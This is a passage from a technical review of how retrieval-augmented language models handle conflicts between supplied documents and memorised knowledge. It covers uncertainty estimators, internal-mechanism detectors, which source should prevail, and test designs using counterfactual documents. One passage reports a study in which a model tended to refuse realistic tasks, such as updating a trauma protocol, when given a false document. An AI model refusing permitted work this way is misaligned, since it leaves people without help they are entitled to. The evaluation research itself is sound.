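With documents from the search software, five of the seven uncertainty estimates fell significantly. Those results are less relevant to ignored context, because the researchers treated an unchanged answer as contradicted whenever it didn't match the reference answer. If the search had fetched Firm B's delivery page, a wrong guess would have counted as negatively consistent even though the model had nothing to ignore. In a second version of the test, a classifier compared the answer with the document, and the estimators again failed the negatively consistent and negatively changed axioms.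 They satisfied the two axioms that require uncertainty to fall and mostly failed the one for unrelated documents.

An uncertainty estimate that fails an axiom can still help detect errors. The axiom compares uncertainty on the same question before and after the document is added, while an operator compares different answers given with the document. Among answers that stayed the same when the relevant document was added, Llama 2's average semantic entropy with the document was 4.11 for wrong answers and 3.11 for right ones. Averages don't determine an AUROC, but this gap suggests that semantic entropy still carried some information about which answers were wrong. Weak memory could explain the gap, since Llama 2 was already uncertain about many of these questions without a document.

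### Confidence when the document prevails

A model can also follow a document that contradicts what it remembers. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, studied this outcome with three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. They had another model write misleading passages for questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, then sampled 15 answers per question with and without the passage. They looked at questions that a model answered mostly correctly without the passage and mostly incorrectly with it.

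The distribution of uncertainty on those wrong answers narrowed in all three models, and in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-12B it also shifted clearly towards lower values. If conflict produced doubt, uncertainty should have been higher. *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts* reports the same finding in nearly the same words and appears to describe the same experiment, so it doesn't count as independent support.

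These models followed their context, and the prompt for supplied sources had told them to answer only with the facts in those sources. Their answers were faithful to the sources but false, like a reply of "14 days" based on a policy that Firm A has since replaced. The study bears on the objection because it shows that a conflict between memory and document can occur without signs of doubt. However, it doesn't measure what happens when a model answers from memory instead.

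The selection of questions may also exaggerate the effect. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions on which most answers became wrong. The passage had a strong influence in those cases, so one would expect the answers to agree. Their uncertainty score is also unusual because it depends on the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit would lower the uncertainty without changing any probability, so some of the shift might not reflect greater confidence in the usual sense.

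### Adding a comparison with the document

If the estimates fail because they don't compare the answer with the document, adding such a comparison should improve them. Soudani and colleagues propose a correction that does this. It multiplies the uncertainty U of the answer given with the document:

U′ = (k₄ − k₁E − k₂R₁ − k₃R₂) × U

E measures how closely the model's answers with and without the document agree. R₁ measures how well the document supports the answer given without it, and R₂ measures how well it supports the answer given with it. All three range from 0 to 1. The researchers chose the weights on separate validation questions, aiming to satisfy the axioms and raise the AUROC. Their best version uses the weights k₁ = 0.05, k₂ = 0.05, k₃ = 0.90 and k₄ = 1.20, and computes R₁ and R₂ with MiniCheck, a model trained to check statements against a document.

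When Firm A's model answers "30 days" both with and without the 14-day policy in its prompt, E is 1 and both support scores should be near 0, so the multiplier is 1.20 − 0.05 = 1.15. If the policy were 30 days, E and both support scores would be near 1 and the multiplier would be 0.20. The correction therefore cuts uncertainty by 80% for a supported answer and raises it by 15% for a contradicted one.

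The correction multiplies the original score, so it can't change a score of zero, which is the discrete semantic entropy of ten identical answers. EigV doesn't have this problem because its lowest value is 1. For ten identical answers, the corrected EigV would be 1.15 if the policy contradicted them and 0.20 if it supported them.

The correction improved semantic entropy's AUROC on all three question sets. The table gives the results for Llama 2 with Contriever, one of the search programs. The two right-hand columns give the share of unchanged wrong answers whose uncertainty rose when the model was given the document, as the negatively consistent axiom requires.

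| Questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | Share rising before | Share rising after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.67 | 0.76 | 34% | 33% |
| TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.80 | 36% | 50% |
| PopQA | 0.64 | 0.72 | 32% | 32% |

Soudani and colleagues' claim that the AUROC improves as more answers satisfy the axioms doesn't hold for the negatively consistent axiom. On two of the three sets, the AUROC rose by more than 0.08 while the share of answers satisfying that axiom stayed flat or fell slightly. A 15% increase makes little difference here because it can't restore a score that the document has cut by more than 13%.

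Most of the improvement probably came from lowering the uncertainty of supported answers. In the experiments, reducing k₃, the weight on the document's support for the final answer, consistently lowered the AUROC. This fits the premise that ordinary uncertainty estimates don't compare answers with the document, but it also means that much of the corrected score's success comes from the checker rather than the uncertainty estimate.

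### Contradictory and counterfactual passages

Hajji and colleagues tested uncertainty estimators separately on extrinsic and intrinsic hallucinations, using six open models with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, two Mistral models, Falcon, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. For extrinsic hallucinations, they used two closed-book tasks from HalluLens, and semantic entropy did best. For intrinsic hallucinations, they combined unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 with FaithEval's self-contradictory and counterfactual passages. Attention-based methods did best on these, while semantic entropy and the other sampling methods did poorly.

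The clearest figures come from Qwen-2.5-7B on FaithEval-inconsistent, the part of FaithEval in which the passages contradict themselves:

| Estimator | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.469 |
| Perplexity | 0.504 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.510 |
| RAUQ, original version | 0.709 |
| RAUQ with input attention | 0.722 |

On all the datasets combined, Qwen's semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.772, and the original RAUQ had 0.784. Judged by these numbers alone, the methods seem almost interchangeable.

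RAUQ (recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification) is a method that Vazhentsev and others introduced in 2025. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier token as it processes the current one. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute their own weights. Vazhentsev and others observed that in a few heads, attention to the preceding token tends to drop when the model makes an error.

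For each layer, RAUQ picks the head with the highest average attention to the preceding token. It then goes through the answer and gives token t a confidence of

c(t) = α p(t) + (1 − α) a(t) c(t − 1)

Here p(t) is the token's probability, a(t) is the chosen head's attention to the preceding token, and α sets the balance between them. A token gets low confidence if it was improbable, if the head attended little to the preceding token, or if that preceding token had low confidence. The layer's uncertainty is the average negative logarithm of these confidences, and the highest value across layers is the final score.

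Suppose the model answers "30 days", with probabilities of 0.95 for "30" and 0.98 for "days", and α is 0.5. If the attention from "days" to "30" is 0.6, the second token's confidence is 0.78 and the layer's uncertainty is 0.15. If the attention is 0.1, the confidence falls to 0.54 and the uncertainty rises to 0.34. A score based only on token probabilities would be the same in both cases.

Hajji and colleagues' input-attention version replaces a(t) with the average attention to all input tokens, including the passage. They reason that a model that attends little to its input is probably relying on memory. If so, this measure would help detect ignored context, although a model could attend closely to "14 days" and still answer 30.

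One reason not to read the 0.722 as evidence that RAUQ detects ignored documents is that Hajji and colleagues tuned α on the same benchmarks they report results on. They tried nine values and kept the one with the highest AUROC on HalluLens, SQuAD 2.0 and FaithEval. Semantic entropy had no parameter tuned in this way, so the comparison favours RAUQ.

The averaging also means that input attention can have little effect on the score. A token's attention weights sum to 1, so their average over a 500-token input can't exceed 0.002. With a(t) that small, every token after the first has a confidence of about α p(t). If the first token's confidence is its probability, as in the version Agnimo and colleagues ran, the score is almost exactly the average negative log probability plus a term that depends only on the number of tokens. With α at 0.5, that term is 0.35 for a two-token answer and 0.62 for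 a ten-token one. Perplexity, which ranks answers by average log probability alone, scored 0.504 on this test, so much of RAUQ's 0.722 may reflect answer length. Comparing RAUQ with a token count would help settle this.

The passages don't test for ignored context either. If Firm A's policy gives 14 days in one paragraph and 30 in another, a careful reader can't tell which is right, so the context isn't sufficient and the model should point out the contradiction. SQuAD's unanswerable questions resemble the question about Firm B when the context contains only the delivery page, so wrong answers to them are missing-knowledge errors.

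FaithEval's counterfactual passages are closer to the Firm A case, because the model should answer from the passage and not from common knowledge. If it gives the commonly known answer, it has probably relied on memory even though the passage was sufficient. Hajji and colleagues include these passages in their combined intrinsic score but don't report a separate result for them, so the poor performance of semantic entropy could come mainly from the other two sets.

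### Long answers and the token-count baseline

Agnimo and colleagues ran a broader test that includes the token count missing from Hajji and colleagues' comparison. They tested 46 estimators on the three HalluLens tasks and on RAGTruth, in which people labelled answers for hallucinations about a supplied text. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat because RAGTruth contains labelled answers from these models. All three are old, so the estimators might rank differently on newer models.

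These are some of the AUROCs, averaged over the three models:

| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens in the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| AttentionScore | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
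| RAUQ, original version | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On average, semantic entropy did worse than chance on RAGTruth, the only one of the four datasets with supplied texts. Its AUROC for Mistral was only 0.32, so wrong answers tended to have lower entropy than right ones. RAUQ did no better with a default α of 0.5, which the researchers hadn't tuned to the test. The argument about missing comparisons may not apply to P(True), but P(True) was still close to chance on average, though it reached 0.63 on the larger Llama model.

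No estimator in the table beat a count of the answer's tokens on RAGTruth. Longer answers have more room for an unsupported claim, and for the larger Llama model the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. This helps maximum sequence probability, which scores longer answers as more uncertain. Perplexity, which averages out length, had an AUROC of only 0.44.

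To control for length, Agnimo and colleagues also divided the answers into five groups of similar length. Within the groups, token count performed close to chance, as expected. For Mistral, maximum sequence probability still had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75, so it carried information beyond length. For both Llama models, it fell to around chance or below. An evaluator who had tested only Mistral would therefore have recommended a score that fails on the Llama models.

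RAGTruth's low scores don't isolate the effect of supplying a document, because its tasks also differ from PreciseWikiQA's in other ways. RAGTruth's answers average 194 tokens and include summaries and descriptions of structured data, whereas PreciseWikiQA asks for short facts. Two long summaries can both be accurate without implying each other, so semantic entropy may put them in different groups and treat harmless variation as uncertainty.

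RAGTruth distinguishes claims that conflict with the supplied text from claims that merely lack support in it. The best estimator for conflicts had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.75, depending on the model, while the best for unsupported claims had 0.58 to 0.68. Conflicts are closer to ignored context, so these results suggest that uncertainty estimates are not especially bad at detecting ignored documents.

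These are the highest of 45 results for each model, picked after the test, so they overstate what an operator could expect. The labels also don't show why a conflict arose. A model that misreads a restaurant's opening hours in a table has contradicted its context, but it may have no memory of the restaurant. Many of these conflicts may therefore belong in the weak-memory row of the two-by-two table, where uncertainty estimates can work if the argument is right.

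### Comparing probabilities with and without the document

The estimates so far use the probability of an answer given the document. Comparing it with the probability of the same answer without the document gives a more direct measure of whether the document made a difference:

log ratio = ln [P(answer | question, document) ÷ P(answer | question)]

The evaluator takes the answer the model gave with the document and has the model score that exact answer with the document removed. This requires one extra pass through the model and access to its token probabilities. If "30 days" has a probability of 0.92 with the policy document and 0.90 without it, the log ratio is ln(0.92 ÷ 0.90) = 0.02, so the policy hardly affected the answer.

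That doesn't make the answer wrong. The ratio would also be 0.02 if the policy said 30 days and simply agreed with what the model already remembered. A high ratio doesn't make an answer right either, because a model can take the wrong figure from the document:

| Refund policy in the context | Answer | Probability with document | Probability without | Log ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
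| 14 days | 30 days | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.02 | Wrong, document ignored |
| 30 days | 30 days | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.02 | Right |
| 14 days | 14 days | 0.90 | 0.03 | 3.40 | Right |
| 14 days, with 21 for exchanges | 21 days | 0.60 | 0.02 | 3.40 | Wrong, document misread |

The ratio measures how much the document influenced the answer, so an evaluation must also check whether the document supports that answer. If the policy contradicts "30 days" and the ratio is near zero, the model probably answered from memory. If the policy contradicts "21 days" and the ratio is high, the model probably misread the policy.

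Agnimo and colleagues tested a related score called pointwise mutual information. They averaged the log ratio over the answer's tokens and treated a low ratio as a sign of uncertainty. On RAGTruth the score's AUROC was 0.33, so the hallucinated answers tended to have higher ratios than the others. But their version doesn't measure the influence of the document alone, because it removes the whole prompt, including the question, and having the question makes almost any sensible answer more probable.

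Soudani and colleagues also tested their correction without MiniCheck, which checks whether the document supports the answer. In its place, they measured the document's influence on the answer by how much each token's probabilities changed when they removed the document but kept the question. This version did far worse than the one with MiniCheck. It slightly lowered semantic entropy's AUROC on all three question sets, for example from 0.64 to 0.63 on PopQA, where the MiniCheck version raised it to 0.72.

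## Why models ignore context, how often, and when they should

An evaluator can tell that a model probably answered from memory by comparing its answer with the document, and by comparing the answer's probability with and without the document. These comparisons can't show that the model was wrong to use its memory. That depends on which source it should have followed, which the evaluator has to decide before counting errors. Suppose a model's memory and its documents disagree on 100 questions, and the documents are right on 80 of them. The model follows the document on 90 questions, 72 where it is right and 18 where it is wrong, and answers the other 10 from memory. If the model was supposed to follow the documents, it made 10 errors by ignoring them. If it was supposed to give the correct answer, it made at least 26 errors, 8 from ignoring a correct document and 18 from repeating an incorrect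 one.

### What makes a model ignore its document

The most obvious cause is a strong memory of a different answer. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested this with 450 questions from PopQA, most of them about creative works, such as who directed a film. Each question came with a sentence that gave a false answer. Monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page stood in for how well the models had memorized the fact. The models saw the sentence either on its own with the question or after they had already answered the question in an earlier turn. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence, for the least viewed third of subjects (obscure) and the most viewed third (famous):

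| Model | Sentence alone, obscure | Sentence alone, famous | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |

When the sentence appeared alone, only Llama resisted it often, and mainly on famous subjects. Once the models had given an answer, four of the five resisted much more on famous subjects than on obscure ones. An assistant that has already told a customer "30 days" may therefore be harder to correct with Firm A's 14-day policy than one that reads the policy first. However, the later-turn prompt also included a statement that a new source disagreed, so the earlier answer may not explain the whole difference.

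A model can resist the sentence without answering from memory. DeepSeek gave neither the sentence's answer nor its own in 25.5% of the later-turn tests, so it kept to its own answer in only about 21%. The study is from 2026, and all five developers have since released newer models.

A model may also reject an incoherent document. Jeripity Venkata compares two studies that altered passages in different ways. In a 2021 study, researchers swapped names in existing passages, and models answered from memory about 47% of the time. In a 2024 study, researchers used fluent passages written for the purpose, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Coherence could plausibly explain the gap, but the two studies also used different models, and Jeripity Venkata's own experiment didn't vary coherence.

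A model's accuracy can also depend on where the answer appears in a long text. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023), the best-known experiment on this, varied the position of the passage containing the answer in a list of retrieved passages and found that accuracy was usually highest when that passage came first or last. The models tested are now several generations old, so the result is a reason to vary position in a test, but not an estimate of how much position matters today.

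Distracting passages had only a small effect in a recent test. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models five passages per question. The models' answers matched the reference exactly 56.9% of the time when all five passages were supporting ones, and 54.9% of the time when two of the five were passages that the search software had ranked highly but that lacked the answer. This distraction was mild, since the other three passages were still supporting ones, and models might do much worse with a single relevant page among fifty. The models tested (Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) date from 2024 and early 2025.

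Training also affects whether a model relies on memory or context. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2025 study of how repetition and inconsistency in training data affect this choice. It found that models preferred memory for facts they held with high confidence and context for new ones. Developers can also train a preference deliberately, but Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, found that this can worsen results. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, on questions whose supplied facts were sometimes right, sometimes wrong and sometimes missing. With an ordinary prompt, it gave 27.5 more right answers than wrong ones per hundred questions. With TCR, a published 2026 method that trains the preference, the margin fell to 17.0. The score combines all the kinds of context, so it doesn't show whether the trained version ignored more documents or followed more bad ones.

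### Copying heads and stored knowledge

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) examines a model's internal computation to explain why it contradicts its document. Each layer of a language model updates the internal state of every token in two steps. Attention heads first add information from earlier tokens, including those in the document. A feed-forward layer then adds the output of its own trained weights, which many researchers regard as the model's store of facts. The paper proposes that contradictions occur when "copying heads", which tend to reproduce what they attend to, contribute too little and certain later feed-forward layers contribute too much.

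They give each part a score for every token the model writes:

- **External context score (E).** For each copying head, the software takes the 10% of document tokens that the head attends to most and averages their final-layer states. The score is the cosine similarity between that average and the state of the latest token, so it is high when the model's output resembles what the head was reading.
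- **Parametric knowledge score (P).** The software converts the state before and after a feed-forward layer into probabilities for the next token. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is 0 when they are identical and grows as they differ.

The hallucination score combines them, with positive weights α and β that a regression fits to labelled examples:

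H = α ΣP − β ΣE

The sums run over the selected layers and heads, and the score for a whole response is the average over its tokens.

Suppose a feed-forward layer lowers the probability of "14" from 0.7 to 0.2 and raises the probability of "30" from 0.3 to 0.8. P is then 0.13. It would also be 0.13 if the layer made the reverse change, because the divergence is symmetric. P therefore measures how much a layer changes the prediction, but not whether the change favours memory or the document.

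Sun and colleagues computed the scores for Llama-2-7B-chat on RAGTruth's training examples. For 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, E was higher on average for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones. In the later feed-forward layers, P was higher for hallucinated responses. When they added noise to the copying heads' attention and amplified the suspect layers, the probability of truthful responses changed more than when they made the same changes elsewhere in the model. This is good evidence that these heads and layers matter for writing faithful text, but weaker evidence that they cause hallucinations, because the test used only truthful responses.

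Two other findings complicate the simple account of memory overriding the document. First, the copying heads had often attended to the right information, but the model lost it while generating the answer. A model that writes "30 days" may therefore have attended to "14 days" in the document, even though its answer looks as if the document was "ignored". Second, the feed-forward layers added less when the model had the right answer stored than when it lacked the answer and hallucinated, so a high P is not a reliable sign that the model has a fact stored.

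ReDeEP detected hallucinations slightly better than the methods it was compared with. On RAGTruth, the better of its two versions had an AUROC of 0.75 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.73 for the best competing method. The corresponding figures were 0.82 and 0.81 for Llama-2-13B, and 0.75 and 0.71 for Llama-3-8B. The competing methods didn't include counting the answer's tokens, which had an average AUROC of 0.69 on RAGTruth when Agnimo and colleagues tested it with a partly different set of models.

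Later researchers have questioned both scores. *LUMINA* (2025) points out that the choice of heads and layers depends on the model and dataset, and that its predecessors never checked whether their scores measure the use of context and memory. *FACTUM* (2026) calls the conversion of internal states into token probabilities unreliable. It also objects that E takes in the whole prompt, including instructions, although the published formula uses only the retrieved text. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), ReDeEP gave some responses in a long-context benchmark only a default score of 0.5. *SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) rebuilds both scores with semantic entropy probes and reports gains of 3% to 10%. But its knowledge score is the absolute difference between two entropies, so it still doesn't show which source a layer favoured.

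### Attention to the document

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, use a simpler signal. As the model writes each token, the software calculates a lookback ratio for every attention head:

lookback ratio = A(context) ÷ [A(context) + A(new)]

A(context) is the average attention per token on the supplied text, and A(new) is the average per token on the answer so far. Every head's ratio is averaged over a stretch of the answer, and a classifier uses these averages to predict whether that stretch is faithful.

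Because the formula uses averages, the ratio depends on the document's length as well as its share of the attention. Suppose a head puts 60% of its attention on a 500-token policy and 40% on the ten tokens already written. The averages are 0.0012 and 0.04, so the ratio is 0.03. With a 50-token policy and the same split, the ratio is 0.23. A classifier trained on short documents could therefore make errors on long ones.

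The method also has a problem with very short answers, because when the model writes its first token, there is no earlier answer text to attend to. *LEMON* (2026), which restates the method, sets A(new) to zero at that point, so the ratio is 1 for every head. If the model wrongly replies "30 days", it has already chosen the number before the ratio can carry any information.

Chuang and colleagues trained the classifier on Llama-2-7B-chat's answers to 2,655 questions and its summaries of 1,000 news articles, with GPT-4o marking the unsupported parts. They tested it in two ways. In one, they supplied stretches of text that GPT-4o had already marked as faithful or unfaithful. In the other, the classifier had to judge successive eight-token windows, which is closer to real use because nobody has marked where the errors are. The AUROCs were:

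| Test data | Marked stretches | Eight-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | 0.89–0.91 | 0.85–0.87 |
| Different task | 0.82–0.85 | 0.66 |
| Different task, larger model | 0.74–0.78 | 0.59–0.61 |

The classifier carried over between tasks better than one that used the model's hidden states, which scored 0.56 to 0.59 on windows from a different task. Without new labels, though, even the better classifier will probably give a fairly weak signal on a new task.

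Lookback Lens needs the attention weights of every head and a set of labelled answers. ReDeEP needs attention weights, the internal states around each feed-forward layer, the matrix that converts states into token probabilities, and labelled answers to choose heads and fit its own weights. Both are white-box methods. Neither distinguishes a figure the model ignored from one it misread, because the training labels show only whether the text supports the answer.

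### How current models divide between memory and document

Measuring a model's behaviour requires no access to its internals. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models on questions that all five could answer correctly without help. They added an article or passage supporting a wrong answer, then asked the models to choose an answer and briefly justify it. Some questions came from two existing sets, ConflictQA and FaithEval, and they built the rest from advanced exam questions in health, economics and psychology.

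On every set except FaithEval, the models chose the document's answer in most cases. They did so most often in psychology, where they were also least likely to flag the conflict. Overall, only about a third of the replies pointed out that the document contradicted what the model knew. The models differed in both respects:

| Model | Choice of answer | Flagging the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Among the two that most often kept to memory | Most often of the five |
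| Claude Sonnet 5 | Among the two that most often kept to memory | More often in the justification than in the reasoning |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Closer to the open-weight models | More often in the reasoning than in the justification |
| Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Followed the document more often than GPT and Claude | More often in the reasoning than in the justification |

Users often can't see a model's reasoning, so they may never learn of a conflict that Gemini mentions only there. Every model was more likely to keep its own answer when it flagged the conflict, but Gemini and Qwen sometimes flagged it and chose the document's answer anyway.

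Luo and colleagues also embedded the false documents in realistic requests, such as updating an emergency department's trauma protocol. Claude Sonnet 5 tended to refuse, while GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim. The models flagged nearly all the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which users are least likely to catch.

These results differ from Jeripity Venkata's, in which GPT-5.5 followed a false sentence about 98% of the time when the sentence appeared alone. But GPT-5.5 could answer only 62% of those test questions correctly without the sentence, so it often had no correct answer in memory. Luo and colleagues kept only facts that the models knew, and they used longer documents and multiple-choice answers. How often a model follows documents therefore depends heavily on the test, and evaluators shouldn't report the rate as a fixed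 property of the model.

In Setiawan's main experiment, small models were rarely right when they answered despite misleading text. Each question came with one passage edited to support a wrong answer and four passages that contained no answer. Of the 2,350 answers the models gave, 59.6% repeated the planted answer, 36.2% gave some other wrong answer, and 4.3% gave the right one.

With no passages, the models answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly, so they usually had no right answer for the misleading text to override. The 4.3% therefore doesn't mean that the text overrode their knowledge in the other 95.7%. The percentages also leave out abstentions. The study's counts imply 7,980 opportunities to answer across three models and five abstention methods, with the models abstaining in about 71% of cases and repeating the planted answer in about 18%. The prompts told the models to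 answer only from the passages, so a repeated planted answer is false but faithful to them. Setiawan nonetheless counts every answer as a failure, even a correct one, because the benchmark requires the model to notice the bad passage and abstain.

### Which source should prevail

One position is that the model should follow its document. Operators supply documents because memory goes out of date, and a model that favors its memory can't be corrected by giving it new text. At Firm A, the current policy also determines the right answer, so the model has no competing evidence to consider. The drawback is that the model will repeat bad sources. Pham Van and Tran give the example of a search engine that in 2024 told users to add glue to pizza sauce because it followed a joke in a forum thread.

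Pham Van and Tran argue instead for weighing the sources by their reliability. They give a right answer 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. If π is the share of documents that are right, then any rule that ignores π has an expected score of

S(π) = π S(1) + (1 − π) S(0)

where S(1) is its score on right documents and S(0) its score on wrong ones. This is a straight line. A model that always follows the document scores 2π − 1. If its memory is right 60% of the time whatever the document says, always following memory scores 0.20:

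| Share of documents that are right | Always follow document | Always follow memory |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A system that knows π can use whichever rule is better at each point, so no fixed rule can beat it everywhere. Knowing that the sources disagree isn't enough to choose between them. Pham Van and Tran tested AdaCAD, a method that pushes the model harder towards its document the more the document changes the next-token probabilities. When the document was wrong, the average strength of the push was 0.375 if the model's own answer was right and 0.367 if it wasn't, so the size of the disagreement didn't show which source was right. On 267 questions where the model knew the answer and the document was wrong, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 19.9% for an ordinary prompt.

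Their own system has the model write down what it knows, estimates how reliable each statement is, and keeps the document's answer separate from the model's. A classifier then gives each candidate answer a probability. The user states π, and the system adjusts any answer that came from the document:

logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit π₀

Here logit p is ln[p ÷ (1 − p)], and π₀ is the share of right documents in the classifier's training data, 0.25. If the classifier gives "14 days" a probability of 0.40 and Firm A states that 90% of its documents are right, the adjusted probability is 0.95. The system answers when the best candidate's probability is above 0.5 and otherwise abstains. It scored 45.3 per hundred questions on Pham Van and Tran's own benchmark with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, against 29.4 for the best existing method.

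The argument has limits, several of which Pham Van and Tran report themselves:

- Somebody has to know π. If an operator knows that nearly all its documents are right, always following them is already close to optimal, and the system's advantage disappears.
- The probabilities may not carry over to new material. On ClashEval, an outside test in which 89% of the documents had been altered, the system gave its Llama-based answers an average probability of 0.49, but only 18% were right.
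- Weighing the sources doesn't help when the model knows little. On a set of questions about housing law, the system scored 2.0 with Qwen, while an ordinary prompt scored 11.4.
- The scoring assumes that truth is the goal and that a wrong answer costs as much as a right one gains. Neither need hold for a summary of a contract, or for medical advice.

A third position is that the model should report the conflict. Luo and colleagues want a model to flag the disputed claim, correct it, and make clear which statements come from the document, so that the reader can check them. This protects a user who has unknowingly supplied an inaccurate document, which is the case they designed their standard for. But in Firm A's case the document is right and the model's memory is wrong, so a model that "corrected" 14 days to 30 would introduce an error.

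Acting on every conflict can also stop a model from giving correct answers. Setiawan tested a check that made the model abstain when its confident closed-book answer differed from its answer with the passages. With the check, the share of misleading questions that the models answered fell from 41.6% to 13.3%. But when the passages were good, the models abstained on about half of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Reporting both answers would lose less information than abstaining, though also seeing the model's closed-book answer about the return policy may not help a customer who wants to return a jacket.

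### Stating the authority in the prompt and the scoring guide

None of these positions suits every use, so the operator has to choose one and tell the model. In Jeripity Venkata's results, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time when the prompt told them to use only the document. When it told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the rate fell to 6.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.6% for Claude, 11.8% for Gemini, 50.6% for Llama and 70.8% for DeepSeek. An evaluator who leaves out the instruction is partly measuring each model's guess about what the operator wants.

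The scoring guide must then apply the same rule as the prompt. Suppose the supplied policy gives 14 days and the model remembers 30:

| Reply | Policy has the final say | Truth has the final say | Model must report conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "14 days" | Correct | Correct if the policy is current | Conflict not reported |
| "30 days" | Ignored-context error | Correct if the period is now 30 days | Conflict not reported |
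| "The policy gives 14 days, but I recall 30" | Correct, if the guide allows the remark | Names no single answer to score | Correct |
| "I don't know" | Ignored-context error | Abstention | Conflict not reported |

For Firm A, the prompt could read, "The supplied policy overrides anything you remember. If it doesn't answer the question, say so." The guide would repeat this rule and state which policy to follow if two disagree, for example the one with the later date. For an assistant that searches the open web, the operator might instead ask for the best-supported answer and a note on any disagreement. The guide would then need a reference answer that doesn't depend on the retrieved pages.

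The test prompt should have the same wording as the prompt in the finished product. If the test prompt has stronger instructions to follow the document, ignored-context errors could fall close to zero in testing, and the evaluator would miss errors that customers will see. If the product's prompt has no instruction about which source takes priority, an evaluator can still report how often the model follows each one, but has no agreed basis for calling either choice an error.

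## Building test conditions that separate the errors

Even when the prompt gives the supplied policy the final say, a right answer could come from the policy or from the model's memory, and asking more questions of the same kind won't show which. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* for training data in which each question comes with one document, and the argument carries over to tests. For any model that reads its documents, another could give exactly the same answers by looking only at the questions. Their answers would differ only if somebody changed a document and asked the question again. If the two versions of the document support different answers, a model that gives the same answer both times can be right about at most one of them.

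### Five ways to ask each question

The evaluator therefore asks each question under five conditions and changes as little as possible between them. Suppose Firm C has always allowed 60 days for refunds and the model learned this in training.

1. Ask closed-book in about ten phrasings, enough for Kim and colleagues' labels to settle, with the randomness setting low. This measures what the model can answer from memory and records what it says when it can't.
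2. Ask with a sufficient document, such as Firm C's real policy. This measures whether the model can use a document to answer questions it gets wrong closed-book. On questions it already gets right, this condition checks only that the document does no harm.
3. Ask with a counterfactual document, here the same policy with 60 days changed to 45. Memory and document now disagree, so the answer usually shows which one the model followed.
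4. Ask with the deciding passage removed and the rest of the policy left in place. The model should say that the policy doesn't give the period. If it guesses, it has failed to notice the gap.
5. Ask with an irrelevant document of about the same length, such as a page on parking. This shows how much the answer changes merely because the prompt contains some text.

Ideally the instructions would be the same in every condition, but a model can't follow "answer only from the document" when there is no document. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a study of tampered documents, reports that a model abstained in all 147 runs when it was given three true but irrelevant passages and told to answer only from the context. Closed-book, with a different instruction, the same model had been right 83.7% of the time. The abstentions therefore show that the model obeyed its prompt rather than that it lacked the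 facts. An evaluator can separate the effect of the text from the effect of the instruction by running the irrelevant-document test twice, once with the product's prompt and once with a prompt that allows the model to use its memory.

If the product supplies long documents, it also helps to ask with the deciding passage alone. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, compares four conditions on the same questions: no evidence, the full context, passages chosen by search software, and the supporting passages by themselves. He combines them into the share of the possible improvement that a model achieves:

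recovered share = (S_context − S_none) ÷ (S_alone − S_none)

Two models can have the same accuracy with the full policy manual but differ in how much they gain from it. Suppose both score 60% with the full manual and 70% with only the deciding passage, but one scores 10% closed-book and the other 50%. Compared with its closed-book score, the first model gains 60 points from the passage and 50 from the full manual, so it recovers 83% of the possible gain. The second recovers 10 of a possible 20 points, or 50%.

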